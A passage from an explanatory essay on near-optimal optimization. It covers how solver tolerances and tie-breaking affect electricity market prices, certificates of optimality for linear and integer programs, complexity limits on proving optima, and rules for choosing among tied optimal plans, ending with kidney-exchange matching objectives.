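| 1% | $7.3 million |
| 0.01% | $13.9 million |
| 0.0001% | $9.2 million |
| 0 | $8.1 million |

The highest and lowest figures differ by $6.6 million, or 81% of what the generator earns under the optimal schedules. The changes were much smaller for most generators, and 105 either never ran or had the same schedule at every tolerance.

Sioshansi and Tignor explain that the differences persist because a unit that is on today is more likely to be on tomorrow, since stopping and restarting it costs money. Eldridge and O'Neill add that a deterministic solver tends to favour the same generators on days with similar conditions.

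Sometimes a single hour accounts for much of a generator's annual loss. On 16 September, one generator earned about $234,000 less under the 0.01% tolerance than under the optimal schedule, although its output was almost the same. In one afternoon hour, its price was $502 per MWh under the optimal schedule and $60 under the near-optimal one, because different units were on elsewhere. That day accounted for more than half of the generator's loss for the year.

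Prices varied most in Connecticut, where transmission limits often prevented cheap imports, and profits varied most for flexible generators, many of which run only when demand is high. Investors are supposed to use high prices in such places and hours to judge where new capacity is worth building, but those prices are a poor guide if they depend on which near-optimal schedule the solver stopped at.

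Sioshansi and Tignor reused the offers from one February day throughout the year, so their dollar amounts are illustrative. They also assumed at first that demand does not react to prices. When they let customers cut their use by 0.1% for each 1% rise in price, the largest difference in the basic energy price, before congestion charges, fell from $130 to $26 per MWh, so responsive demand removes much of the instability but not all of it.

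### Large payments from small differences in cost

Customers can gain or lose more than any single generator. In *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment*, Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs (2018) collected 100 schedules for a summer day, using data from PJM's 1,011 generators. All were within 0.1% of the optimum, the tolerance they report for MISO, the operator for much of the central United States. The most expensive schedule cost $28,324 more than the optimal one, which cost $29.5 million. But customers' energy payments ranged from $48.2 million to $55.9 million, a difference of $7.7 million, about 270 times the largest difference in cost.

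The solver found most of these schedules by continuing its search after it had reached the optimum. This search did not target high or low payments, so an operator that targeted them might find a wider range.

Make-whole payments, which guarantee generators' costs, are small compared with the money that a slight change in price moves between customers and generators. Potomac Economics' *IMM Quarterly Report Summer 2025* (2025) gives MISO's average load as 87.4 gigawatts and its average real-time price as $48.56 per MWh. At those averages, a day's electricity is worth about $102 million, so a 1% price change would move about $1 million a day. Make-whole payments totaled $18.9 million for the quarter, or about $0.2 million a day.

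The Irish market operator had to choose between two solvers. EirGrid & SONI's *Solver Choice in the SEM* (2010) compares branch and bound with Lagrangian relaxation on 154 past trading days and 16 day-ahead cases. Branch and bound gave lower production costs in over 83% of cases, but higher prices and higher costs for consumers in over 57%. The objective was to minimize production cost, so by that standard branch and bound was usually the better solver, even when consumers paid more.

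Lagrangian relaxation was the default solver, but in the market's first months the operator sometimes used the other solver's results when the default gave problematic output. It later published a policy that allowed switching solvers only after predefined events, mainly extreme prices, and it reported each case to market participants.

### Reasons to game the schedule

When a place in the schedule is worth money, generators have a reason to compete for it in ways that raise costs. In the fifteen-generator example, the owner of a block unit can "self-commit", which means insisting on running and giving up any make-whole payment. This guarantees the unit a place, and it earns $250 unless all five owners self-commit, in which case the price falls to $10 and each loses $125.

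The 2018 paper by Eldridge and colleagues works out the equilibrium, in which no owner can gain by changing strategy alone. Each owner self-commits with a probability of 83%, so all five do so about 40% of the time. The schedule then costs $2,875 instead of $2,750, which raises the expected cost by about 1.8%. (The paper gives 1.4%, which does not agree with its own cost figures.)

Self-commitment is very common in real markets. The same paper reports that 78% of the units running in MISO were self-committed or self-scheduled. It does not show how many of them were trying to exploit the schedule, and many owners may self-commit because the operator's model represents their power stations poorly. Make-whole payments create their own incentives. JP Morgan exploited such payments in California and settled the case for $410 million.

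### A price that does not depend on the schedule

Eldridge and colleagues remove the incentive in the example by changing how the operator calculates the price. Their pricing calculation lets every unit be partly on, whether or not the schedule includes it, instead of fixing the on/off decisions. The fifth block unit can then supply the last small amount of demand at $15 per MWh, which becomes the price. A block unit now makes no profit whether or not it runs. The five schedules are still tied, but no owner has a reason to care which one the operator picks.

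Their theorem extends this to schedules that differ in cost. Let z be the cost of the chosen schedule, z* the cost of the optimal one and λ a price that is the same for both. The redistribution is the absolute change in what customers gain or lose plus the sum of the absolute changes in generators' profits, compared with the optimal schedule. It satisfies

redistribution ≤ 2(z − z*) + 4(z* − L(λ))

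Here L(λ) is the lower bound on cost that the price gives, just as the fruit prices in the smoothie example gave an upper bound on profit. The difference z* − L(λ) is called the duality gap, and with on/off decisions it may stay above zero even at the best prices.

The proof starts from lost opportunity cost, the extra profit that a generator could make at price λ if it chose its own schedule. Let V be the sum of the highest profits that the generators could make in this way. If supply exactly meets a demand of d, their actual profits before make-whole payments add up to λd − z, which is revenue minus cost. The total lost opportunity cost is therefore

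V − (λd − z) = z − (λd − V) = z − L(λ)

where L(λ) = λd − V. No generator can do better than its own best schedule, so this total is never negative, and L(λ) cannot exceed the cost of any feasible schedule.

A generator's best possible profit depends on the price but not on the operator's schedule. Its actual profit falls short of this by at most its lost opportunity cost, and a make-whole payment can only reduce the shortfall. Its profits under the two schedules therefore differ by at most the sum of its two lost opportunity costs. Over all generators, the changes add up to at most

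(z − L(λ)) + (z* − L(λ)) = (z − z*) + 2(z* − L(λ))

Customers pay λd for energy under either schedule, so their bill changes only through make-whole payments, and the same limit applies to that change. Adding the two limits gives the theorem.

At $25 in the example, L(λ) is $2,500 and the duality gap is $250. The theorem limits redistribution to $1,000. The actual redistribution is $500, because one owner loses $250 and another gains $250. At $15, the duality gap and the limit are both practically zero.

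An operator that does not know z* can still calculate a limit on how much the choice of schedule can have mattered. It replaces z* in the cost gap with the best proved lower bound, and replaces the duality gap with the distance from z to the optimum of the relaxed pricing problem. It could publish this limit with the schedule as a guarantee.

### Four ways to set the price

Eldridge and colleagues tested four pricing models. The standard "restricted" model fixes the on/off decisions. The "partial dispatchable" model lets units in the schedule be partly on but keeps the others off. The "tight" and "loose" dispatchable models let every unit be partly on, and differ in how closely their constraints approximate what generators can do.

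The researchers ran the models on 164 schedules for a test system with 96 generators and 71 schedules for PJM data with about 1,000 generators. They kept schedules within a tolerance of 0.1%. The average redistribution, as a share of the lower bound on total cost, was:

| Pricing model | 96-generator system | PJM data |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 10.1% | 0.80% |
| Partial dispatchable | 25.1% | 0.48% |
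| Tight dispatchable | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| Loose dispatchable | 2.28% | 0.02% |

In both sets of cases, redistribution under the tight model was about 1/80 of what it was under standard pricing. Energy payments in the PJM cases were 1.76 times the system's cost under both models, so the tight model did not make electricity more expensive on average.

The PJM averages depend on which schedules the solver finds. In Eldridge and O'Neill's earlier test of 50 schedules, also with PJM data, standard pricing moved 4.5% of the system's cost on average and at most 18%. Pricing with a relaxed model similar to the tight one moved 0.19% on average and at most 0.37%.

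An operator can therefore reduce the gains and losses that depend on its choice of schedule without narrowing that choice. This is much easier than solving every problem to exact optimality, and it also works when schedules are tied.

### Limits of the pricing remedy

The guarantee is weaker when the relaxation is looser. On the 96-generator system, the gap between a schedule's cost and the relaxed optimum averaged 0.28% in the tight model and about 30% in the loose one, which helps explain the loose model's larger redistributions. The convex hull price gives the smallest limit because it maximizes L(λ). *An Integral Formulation and Convex Hull Pricing for Unit Commitment* (2019) describes this price as computationally demanding and notes that several US markets use an approximation.

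Some of these approximations may not provide this stability. *A Convex Primal Formulation for Convex Hull Pricing* (2016) lists MISO's pricing system as one of them, but Eldridge and colleagues point out that MISO's system lets units outside the schedule set the price only in narrow circumstances. They consider it closer to the partial model, whose prices depend on the schedule and which the theorem does not cover.

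Relaxed prices can also give generators reasons to depart from the schedule. In the 2018 study of 100 schedules, the relaxed model reduced total lost opportunity costs by about 25% compared with standard pricing, but it spread them over 43% of generators instead of 13%. An operator can pay these generators to follow the schedule or penalize them for departing from it. Payments would give them a new reason to distort their offers, and penalties might lead them to offer less flexibility. Eldridge and colleagues leave open whether relaxed prices would make the market more efficient overall.

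The theorem also covers only payments in this market, with profits calculated from offered costs. Two schedules that pay everyone the same can still use different fuels and pollute different towns. A pricing rule gives the operator no reason to prefer either schedule, but an operator with some other interest could still choose between them.

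## Requiring a proved optimum: what it costs to find and to check

A pricing rule can remove the financial reason to prefer one schedule over another, but the optimizer can still choose between them based on fuel, location or anything else the market does not pay for. A more direct remedy is to set the tolerance to zero, so that the checker accepts a plan only with a proof that no feasible plan is better. This takes little computing for linear programs. When decisions must be whole numbers, the proof may take a second, or it may take more computing than anyone has available. The answerer does most of this work, since checking a finished proof is usually faster than finding it.

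### Linear programs in exact fractions

For a linear program, the checker needs a feasible plan and a feasible set of dual prices with exactly the same value, all written as fractions. Ordinary solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each number to about 16 digits, so the two values they produce rarely match exactly.

The answerer can do most of the computation in floating point. The solver only has to identify correctly which constraints hold with equality at the optimal corner. Solving those constraints as equations in exact arithmetic gives the corner, and solving a similar set of equations gives the prices. If the corner and prices fail the check, the solver repeats the calculation with more digits. Casablanca and colleagues prove that every linear program has a level of precision at which a suitably adjusted simplex method takes the same steps as an exact one and returns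 the same solution.

Solving entirely in exact arithmetic would be slower because the fractions can become very long. If 1,000 constraints with six-digit coefficients meet at the optimal corner, the numerators and denominators can have up to 7,500 digits under a standard bound on determinants. A computer can easily check a few thousand such numbers once, but a solver that used them at every step would spend most of its time on long multiplication.

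Mathematicians have known since 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. That size included the number of digits in the data, so more precise data could require more arithmetic steps. In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of steps depends only on the number of unknowns and constraints. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding such an algorithm among the two big open problems in optimization. The other, also described by Kalai (2026) in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, concerned how many edges a path between two corners of a feasible region must follow. OpenAI's models proved that this number can grow faster than any polynomial, so a simplex method that moves only between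 exact corners cannot always be fast. Huiberts expects little practical effect, because the smallest region in the construction has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions and real simplex software uses many other tricks.

Neither result changes the checker's work, since the certificate is still a plan and a set of prices that can be checked using only multiplication, addition and comparison. The new algorithm improves the answerer's worst-case guarantee for producing that certificate, but it does not remove ties, and an integer program may require solving millions of linear programs.

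### What "optimal" means in a solver's log

A solver reports a plan as optimal when the plan meets several tolerances. By default, Gurobi allows a gap of 0.01%, accepts a plan that breaks a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, and treats any value within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number as whole. Users can set the gap to zero, but they can reduce the other two tolerances only to 10⁻⁹.

Such small numbers can matter when a model contains large ones. Suppose opening a warehouse costs $1 million, and an open warehouse can ship up to a million units. The usual constraint is

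units shipped ≤ 1,000,000 · y

where y is 1 if the warehouse is open and 0 if it is closed. A solver may set y to 0.00001, which counts as closed. The plan can then ship ten units from a closed warehouse and pay $10 of the opening cost.

A checker with exact arithmetic would catch this error by substituting the numbers into the constraints. A solver that wrongly rules out better plans is harder to catch, because there is no plan to test. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0* (2024), a report on the solver SCIP, notes that even leading solvers sometimes wrongly report that a plan is optimal or that no feasible plan exists.

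A search for the smallest groups of constraints that contradict each other turned up one such error. Two solvers had declared a group from the test problem bell3binf contradictory, but *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2026) reports a point that satisfies every constraint in the group exactly. *A minimum witness for the 3/2 configuration-linear-program gap in two-weight graph balancing* (2026) points out that a false verdict like this would silently invalidate any claim that depends on it. It therefore decides every such question again in exact fractions, using a separately written simplex program.

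### Why optimality is harder to prove than to refute

If someone claims that a delivery plan costing $10,000 is the cheapest, a single plan costing $9,999 refutes the claim at once. Proving a true claim means ruling out every cheaper plan, and there may be no quick way to do that.

In complexity theory, a yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the proof's length and the checking time are polynomial in the size of the problem. "Is there a plan that costs at most $9,999?" is in NP, because the plan is the proof. A question belongs to coNP if every "no" has such a proof. "Do all plans cost at least $10,000?" is in coNP, because a single plan below $10,000 proves the "no".

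The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. It is NP-hard, so a fast procedure can turn any NP question into the question of whether some set of items within a weight limit reaches a given value. Suppose every optimal set had a short proof of optimality. Whenever the answer to the original question was "no", the optimal set would fall below the given value, and its proof of optimality would also prove the "no". Every NP question would then have short proofs for both answers, so NP would equal coNP.

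Most complexity theorists expect NP and coNP to differ, but there is no public proof. Such a proof would also settle the more famous question of whether P = NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. That question was still publicly open at the end of November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on rumours of unpublished discoveries.

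Asking whether the optimum is exactly $10,000 combines an NP question, whether some plan costs at most $10,000, with a coNP question, whether no plan costs less. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class DP for such combinations. They proved that deciding whether the shortest travelling salesman tour has exactly a given length is among the hardest problems in this class. If the answerer submits a $10,000 plan, that settles the NP question, and the checker's only remaining difficulty is confirming that no plan costs less.

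All this concerns the worst case. Many individual problems have short proofs of optimality, and linear programs always do.

### A proof for four parcels

Suppose a courier can carry 10 kg and must choose among four parcels:

| Parcel | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | $30 |
| B | 5 kg | $24 |
| C | 5 kg | $20 |
| D | 4 kg | $12 |

The best choice is B and C, worth $44. If the courier could carry fractions of parcels, all of A and four-fifths of B would be worth $49.20, so the relaxed problem alone does not prove that $44 is optimal. A branch-and-bound solver therefore splits the problem into cases:

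| Case | Proof that it cannot exceed $44 |
|---|---|
| A stays behind | The remaining parcels are worth at most $44 (see below) |
| A and B go | They weigh 11 kg, so this is impossible |
| A and C go, B stays | They weigh 11 kg, so this is impossible |
| A goes, B and C stay | A and D together are worth $42 |

Write a, b, c and d for the fraction of each parcel that the courier takes. In the first case, multiply the weight limit 5b + 5c + 4d ≤ 10 by 4, and add 4 times the inequality b ≤ 1:

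24b + 20c + 16d ≤ 44

Each coefficient is at least the value of its parcel, so the total value cannot exceed $44. The checker verifies this line and the three simpler ones, and confirms that the four cases cover every possibility. The check does not depend on how the solver chose the cases.

A different proof needs no cases at all. Divide the full weight limit by 6 and drop the terms for C and D, which cannot be negative. This leaves a + (5/6)b ≤ 10/6. Adding one-sixth of b ≤ 1 gives

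a + b ≤ 11/6

Since a and b must be whole numbers, their sum is at most 1. The same steps give a + c ≤ 1. Now add 3 times the weight limit, 9 times the first new inequality and 5 times the second:

32a + 24b + 20c + 12d ≤ 44

This again proves that no selection is worth more than $44.

On larger problems, the length of a proof can depend enormously on the method used, and so on which steps the checker allows. In a classic example due to Robert Jeroslow, the task is to choose exactly half of an odd number of people. With 101 people, the number chosen must equal 50.5, which is impossible. But if a solver splits cases on one person at a time, the relaxed problem, which allows fractions, stays feasible until at least 51 people have been fixed, so the tree has at least 2⁵¹ cases, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. Rounding proves the same thing in two steps, since a whole number at most 50.5 is at most 50, and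 one at least 50.5 is at least 51.

### Certificates for integer programs

*Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) presents VIPR, a file format for such proofs. A VIPR file contains the problem, the proposed plan and a numbered list of derived inequalities. Each inequality comes with a reason, which can cite earlier inequalities by line number (*Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis*, 2024). As in the parcel example, the permitted steps are adding multiples of inequalities, rounding, and splitting into cases.

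Because these steps are simple, the checking program can be short. One VIPR checker has a computer-checked proof of correctness. Simple steps also move work from the checker to the solver, which has to output a more detailed proof, according to *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023). In tests of an exact version of SCIP, *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (2021) found that checking took much less time on average than solving.

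A valid VIPR file proves optimality only for the problem written in it, as *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) notes, so a careful checker must compare that problem with its own. Presolving, in which a solver simplifies the problem before searching, complicates this comparison. SCIP 10 writes its proof for the simplified problem and separately shows that the final plan is feasible in the original one. If the simplification wrongly removed parcel B, the solver could return A and D with a valid proof that $42 is optimal for the simplified problem.

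Another format, VeriPB, can also cover presolving for problems in which every decision is yes or no and all the data are whole numbers. Its rules let a solver discard feasible plans if it proves that at least one optimal plan remains. Because this preserves the optimal value, a solver can add the tie-settling constraints that Demeulemeester and colleagues warn about and still produce a valid proof of that value.

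The extra time for writing these proofs varies. In tests of PaPILO, SCIP's presolving software, the 2024 SCIP report measured an increase of 27% to 54% when presolving ran in parallel but proof logging did not. *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024) measured an increase of less than 6% on its test sets. Logging can take much longer if it repeats unchanged terms. For one problem with 262,144 terms in its objective, reprinting them all after every change would have produced a certificate of about 138 GB and taken 6,625 seconds. Recording only the changes took 3.3 seconds.

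### The price of exactness

SCIP 10 can solve mixed-integer linear programs with no numerical tolerance at all. Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, compare this exact mode with two floating-point versions, one with default settings and one without the features that the exact mode lacks. They used a standard collection of test problems, three random seeds for each and a limit of two hours per run. These are the results for the 350 runs that at least one version completed, with times as geometric means:

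| Version | Runs completed | Time over all 350 runs | Time over the 153 runs that all versions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 2,731 s | 798 s |
| Floating-point, reduced | 235 | 1,059 s | 223 s |
| Floating-point, default | 342 | 255 s | 118 s |

On the 153 runs that every version completed, the exact mode was 6.8 times slower than the default. Missing features account for a factor of about 1.9, which further development might reduce. The remaining factor of 3.6 comes from exactness and a longer search. The exact mode examined about two and a half times as many cases as the reduced version, partly because exactly feasible plans are harder to find and partly because it had to close the gap completely. These averages leave out the hardest problems, and the exact mode completed fewer than half as many runs as the default. Writing a certificate adds time, although Hojny and colleagues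 report that neither writing nor checking it takes longer than solving the problem.

In 2006, a team using the program Concorde proved that a travelling salesman tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip was the shortest possible. The proof took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines, but a separate program can check the stored proof in weeks.

The last part of a proof can take an especially large amount of computation. In 2004, Concorde's developers and a colleague proved that the shortest tour of 24,978 places in Sweden measures 855,597 units. A heuristic search had already found this tour when the proved lower bound was 855,595. Raising the bound by the last two units, or 0.0002%, took about eight years of processor time. A checker that accepted only tours of at most 855,597 units would have accepted the same known tours without this final effort, which proved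 that no shorter tour exists.

### Where some tolerance has to stay

For some problems, theory gives a price for each reduction in tolerance. An approximation scheme is a method that can reach any tolerance ε above zero but takes longer as ε shrinks. In the knapsack problem with n items, let v be the value of the most valuable item that fits. The scheme rounds every value down to a multiple of

K = εv/n

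and solves the rounded problem exactly. Each item loses less than K, so a whole selection loses less than nK = εv, which is at most a fraction ε of the optimum. The rounded problem has at most n²/ε possible totals, and considering each item at each total takes about n³/ε steps. For 100 items, this is 10⁸ steps at a tolerance of 1% and 10¹² at 0.0001%. Exactness requires the original values, and if these have 30 digits, the same method could take about 10³⁴ steps.

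Many problems cannot have a scheme this fast unless P = NP. If all costs are whole numbers and the optimal cost is below 1,000, any plan within 0.1% of the optimum must be exactly optimal, because the next possible cost is at least 1 higher. A scheme that runs in time polynomial in both the problem size and 1/ε would therefore quickly solve every problem with small whole-number costs. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard even if every distance is 1 or 2, so such a scheme for it would prove that P = NP.

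Theorists have also derived more detailed limits on approximation schemes from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in October 2026 that its models had disproved the hypothesis, and that independent researchers were examining the result. Limits that rest only on this hypothesis are therefore in doubt. The arguments here use only the weaker assumption that P and NP differ.

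For other problems, even a fixed tolerance is out of reach if it is below some threshold. In the vertex cover problem, for example, a city wants to put cameras at as few junctions as possible so that every street has a camera on at least one end. A simple method picks any street without a camera, puts cameras at both its ends, and repeats until every street has one. If it picks m streets, it uses 2m cameras. No two of the chosen streets share a junction, so any solution needs at least m cameras. The method therefore never uses more than twice the minimum, and the list of chosen streets is the certificate.

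The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of proofs by an OpenAI model, includes a proof that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it unless P = NP. The proof builds on the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), which shows that any NP proof can be rewritten so that a checker who reads only a few random places will probably notice if it is false. Researchers use this theorem to turn yes-or-no logical questions into optimization problems whose best solutions differ greatly in size depending on the answer. Here, the city needs at most k cameras if the answer is yes and almost 2k if it is no.

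The same gap limits certificates. Suppose every city had a short proof of a lower bound within a factor of 1.9 of its true minimum. In a "no" case with a minimum above 1.9k, the bound would exceed k and rule out a "yes". Every "no" would then have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP. Requiring a certified gap well below this threshold therefore means waiting very long for some proofs, unless widely held beliefs about complexity are wrong.

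The catalogue also includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which states that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is enough (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced*, 2026). The conjecture implies that many optimization problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard relaxation does (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). One example is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network in two so that as many links as possible run between the parts. A known method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and guaranteeing any higher fixed percentage is NP-hard.

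These results apply to the hardest cases. A particular city's camera problem may be easy to solve exactly, so citing a general hardness theorem does not show that the answerer's own problem is hard.

### Who supplies the bound

When the answerer supplies both the plan and the bound, it also controls the certified gap. Suppose a courier company has a private reason to carry parcel D. It proposes A and D, worth $42, and can choose how much of the proof to complete:

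| Proof supplied | Proved upper bound | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|
| Total value of all parcels | $86 | 105% |
| Relaxed problem, no cases | $49.20 | 17.1% |
| Cases for A, then for B | $46 | 9.5% |
| All four cases | $44 | 4.8% |

Every bound in the table is true. If the company stops at $49.20 and says the rest of the proof would take too long, a customer might conclude that $42 is about as good as anyone can expect. The full proof would show that up to $2 was still available.

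The company gains nothing from a weak bound if the checker fixes the required gap in advance and rejects anything above it. For a maximization problem, a certified gap of at most g guarantees

value ≥ bound / (1 + g) ≥ z* / (1 + g)

because a true bound is never below the optimum z*. At a required gap of 1%, the plan worth $42 would need a bound of at most $42.42, and no such proof exists. At 5%, it passes only with the full proof.

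A fixed requirement can also reject good plans, as with the loose bound on the tilted triangle. An honest company that proposes B and C but has time to solve only the relaxed problem can certify a gap of 11.8%. If the checker loosens its requirement to 20% to accept that plan, the dishonest company's plan also passes. The checker can reduce the pressure to loosen the requirement by getting the bound from someone else, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. It can also invite others to submit better plans, which are easy to check. But if nobody else can tighten the bound or find a better plan, the checker still cannot tell whether the company that submitted the plan could have.

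### What a zero tolerance leaves open

A tiny change in the data can completely change the exact optimum. If parcel B weighs one gram more than its label says, B and C together exceed the courier's limit, and the best choice becomes A and D. The proof that B and C were optimal was valid for the labelled weights, but whoever controls the scales can decide which pair is sent.

When costs are uncertain, exactness also adds little accuracy. Suppose the true cost of every plan is within a fraction δ of its estimated cost. A plan within a tolerance ε of the estimated optimum then costs at most

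(1 + ε)(1 + δ) / (1 − δ)

times the true minimum. If the estimates are accurate to 1%, an exactly optimal plan is guaranteed to be within 2.02% of the true minimum, and a plan at Gurobi's default tolerance within 2.03%. The main benefit of exactness in such a case is that it limits the answerer's choice, as on the tilted triangle, where a unique optimum fixes x₂.

Exactness does nothing about ties, so in the assignment problem with three workers, the answerer can still choose any of the six assignments.

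## Tie-breaking rules: how they work and what they cost

A tie-breaking rule removes the answerer's choice among tied optima by specifying in advance which one it must return. For this to work, the rule must single out one optimum, and the checker must be able to confirm that the answerer followed the rule. The problem of assigning three workers to three jobs, where all six schedules cost 9, is small enough to test the main rules by hand.

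### Dictionary order

Lexicographic order ranks plans the way a dictionary orders words. Someone lists the decisions in a fixed order, with a preferred value for each. Of two tied plans, the one with the preferred value at the first decision where they differ comes first. Any two different plans differ in at least one decision, so only one plan can come first overall.

Suppose the list goes through the cost table row by row, starting with "worker 1 does job A", and ranks yes above no. The answerer proves that the optimum is 9, fixes the cost at 9 and tests whether worker 1 can do job A. Worker 1 can, so the answerer adds this as a constraint and moves to the next cell. Worker 2 can no longer have job A but can have job B, which leaves job C for worker 3. The resulting schedule is A, B, C.

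This procedure can take one extra optimization for every decision. A single optimization gives the same result if its weights shrink fast enough. For example, the nine cells can have bonuses of 256, 128, 64 and so on down to 1, with the optimizer minimizing 512 times the cost, minus the bonuses. The bonuses total 511, so they can never outweigh one dollar of cost, and each bonus is larger than all the later ones combined.

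| Jobs of workers 1, 2, 3 | Bonus | 512 × cost − bonus | Above the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 273 | 4,335 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 266 | 4,342 | 0.16% |
| B, A, C | 161 | 4,447 | 2.6% |
| B, C, A | 140 | 4,468 | 3.1% |
| C, A, B | 98 | 4,510 | 4.0% |
| C, B, A | 84 | 4,524 | 4.4% |

To confirm the tie-break, the checker needs a second set of prices, such as 236, 14 and 1 for the workers and 20, 2 and 0 for the jobs. In every cell, the worker's price plus the job's price is at least the bonus, so no schedule's total bonus can exceed 273, the sum of all six prices. The two prices add up to exactly the bonus only in the three cells that the schedule A, B, C uses, so only that schedule reaches 273.

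With 20 workers and 20 jobs there are 400 worker-job pairs, and the largest bonus has 121 digits. Ordinary solvers keep about 16 digits, so rounding would erase most of the bonuses. Breaking ties in stages keeps the numbers short but may take up to 400 further optimizations.

### The smallest sum of squares

When the unknowns can take fractional values, another rule is to choose the optimal plan with the smallest sum of squares, called the least-norm solution. Only one plan can have the smallest sum. If two different optimal plans tied for it, their average would also be optimal and would have a smaller sum, because the square of the average of two different numbers is less than the average of their squares.

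The answerer can apply the rule in two stages, first minimizing the cost and then the sum of squares at that cost. For linear programs, Olvi Mangasarian and Robert Meyer proved in 1979 that one stage is enough. Adding a small multiple of the sum of squares to the objective selects exactly the least-norm optimum, provided the multiple is below some positive threshold. On the first triangle, where the goal is to maximize x₁, the combined problem is to minimize

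−x₁ + (w/2)(x₁² + x₂²)

The least-norm optimum is (100, 1), and it solves the combined problem for every positive w up to 1/99. At w = 0.02 the squares carry too much weight, and the solution moves to (75.5, 25.5), which is far from optimal.

The threshold usually can't be determined from the data, but the checker does not need it. If the combined problem returns a plan whose cost equals the proved optimum, then no other optimal plan has a smaller sum of squares, because every other optimal plan has the same cost and a combined objective at least as high.

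On the assignment problem, this rule gives every worker a third of every job, the same result as an interior-point method. The squares of the nine shares add up to 1, compared with 3 for each schedule that assigns whole jobs. If the jobs are indivisible, requiring whole numbers does not break the tie, because all six schedules have the same sum of squares.

The thirds make sense as an equal-sharing rule. If the jobs recur daily, the workers can rotate through them over three days, or a lottery can give each worker each job with probability one-third. But equal shares do not determine the rotation. If the daily assignments to workers 1, 2 and 3 are ABC, BCA and CAB, worker 2 has job B whenever worker 1 has job A. If they are ACB, BAC and CBA, worker 2 has job C whenever worker 1 has job A. So an answerer with a preference about who works alongside whom still has a choice.

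### Random numbers

A rule can also give each decision a random number and choose the tied plan whose "yes" decisions have the lowest total. The numbers can be short. Ketan Mulmuley, Umesh Vazirani and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1987 that if n yes-or-no decisions receive independent random whole numbers from 1 to N, the chance that two plans still tie for the lowest total is at most n/N.

If the numbers for all decisions but one are fixed, the lowest total among plans where that decision is yes equals its number plus a constant, and the lowest total among plans where it is no is another constant. These two totals are equal for at most one value of the decision's number, which comes up with probability at most 1/N. If two plans tie for the lowest total, they differ on some decision, and the two totals for that decision are equal. Adding the probabilities for all n decisions shows that the chance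 of a tie is at most n/N.

If each of the 400 cells in the larger assignment problem gets a random number up to 400,000, the chance that a tie remains is at most one in a thousand. These numbers have at most six digits, whereas the lexicographic bonuses have up to 121.

On the three-worker problem, each of the six schedules has the same chance by symmetry, but the chances are uneven in the school example. There, the three places can go to the twins and one of three individual applicants, or to all three individual applicants. Suppose each of the five children draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the school chooses the plan whose admitted children have the highest total. It then chooses the plan without the twins 32.5% of the time and each of the other three plans 22.5% of the time. The twins get in 67.5% of the time, compared with 75% if the school drew one of the four plans at random,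 and each individual applicant gets in 55% of the time instead of 50%. A random tie-breaking rule therefore has to specify what is drawn at random.

The random numbers should also come from outside the answerer, after the problem is fixed. An answerer that draws them privately can discard results it dislikes. With ten attempts on the three-worker problem, it would get the schedule it wants 84% of the time. *EIP-7956* (Aryaethn, 2025) proposes a rule of this kind for the Ethereum blockchain, where whoever assembles a block of transactions can profit from choosing their order. The draft rule combines each transaction's identifying code with a random number that nobody knows until the time slot begins, and sorts the transactions by the result. Anyone can then recompute the order.

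The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which auctions radio licences, has long settled ties with random numbers. If several companies bid the same highest amount for a licence, the bid with the highest random number becomes the provisional winner. Package bids, which cover several licences at once, need a second optimization because different combinations of bids can bring in the same revenue. The software first finds the maximum revenue, then picks the combination with the highest sum of random numbers from those that reach it. The random numbers have to grow with the size of the package, because otherwise combinations of many small bids would usually win by having more numbers to add up.

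The FCC's *Auction 110 Assignment Phase Technical Guide* (2021) explains that in some newer auctions, companies first win a number of interchangeable frequency blocks and then bid for specific frequencies. A company that doesn't care which frequencies it gets has no reason to pay extra. If no company offers extra, every permitted arrangement ties.

### Ranked objectives for kidneys

Random numbers and dictionary order settle a tie without asking which plan is better. Many organisations prefer to rank further objectives. NHS Blood and Transplant's *UK Living Kidney Sharing Scheme* runs a matching procedure four times a year. Slides by Burnapp, Lumsdaine and Shorrock put the size of a run at 200 to 300 patient-donor pairs, with 2,000 to 5,000 possible transplants between them. The procedure applies these objectives in order:

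1. Maximize the number of two-way exchanges, including those embedded in three-way exchanges.
2. Maximize the number of transplants.
3. Minimize the number of three-way exchanges.
4. Maximize the number of three-way exchanges that contain an embedded two-way exchange.
5. Maximize a total score, which favours certain matches, such as those for patients who are hard to match.

An embedded exchange means that two of the three pairs could also swap directly. If the third pair drops out, those two can still go ahead.

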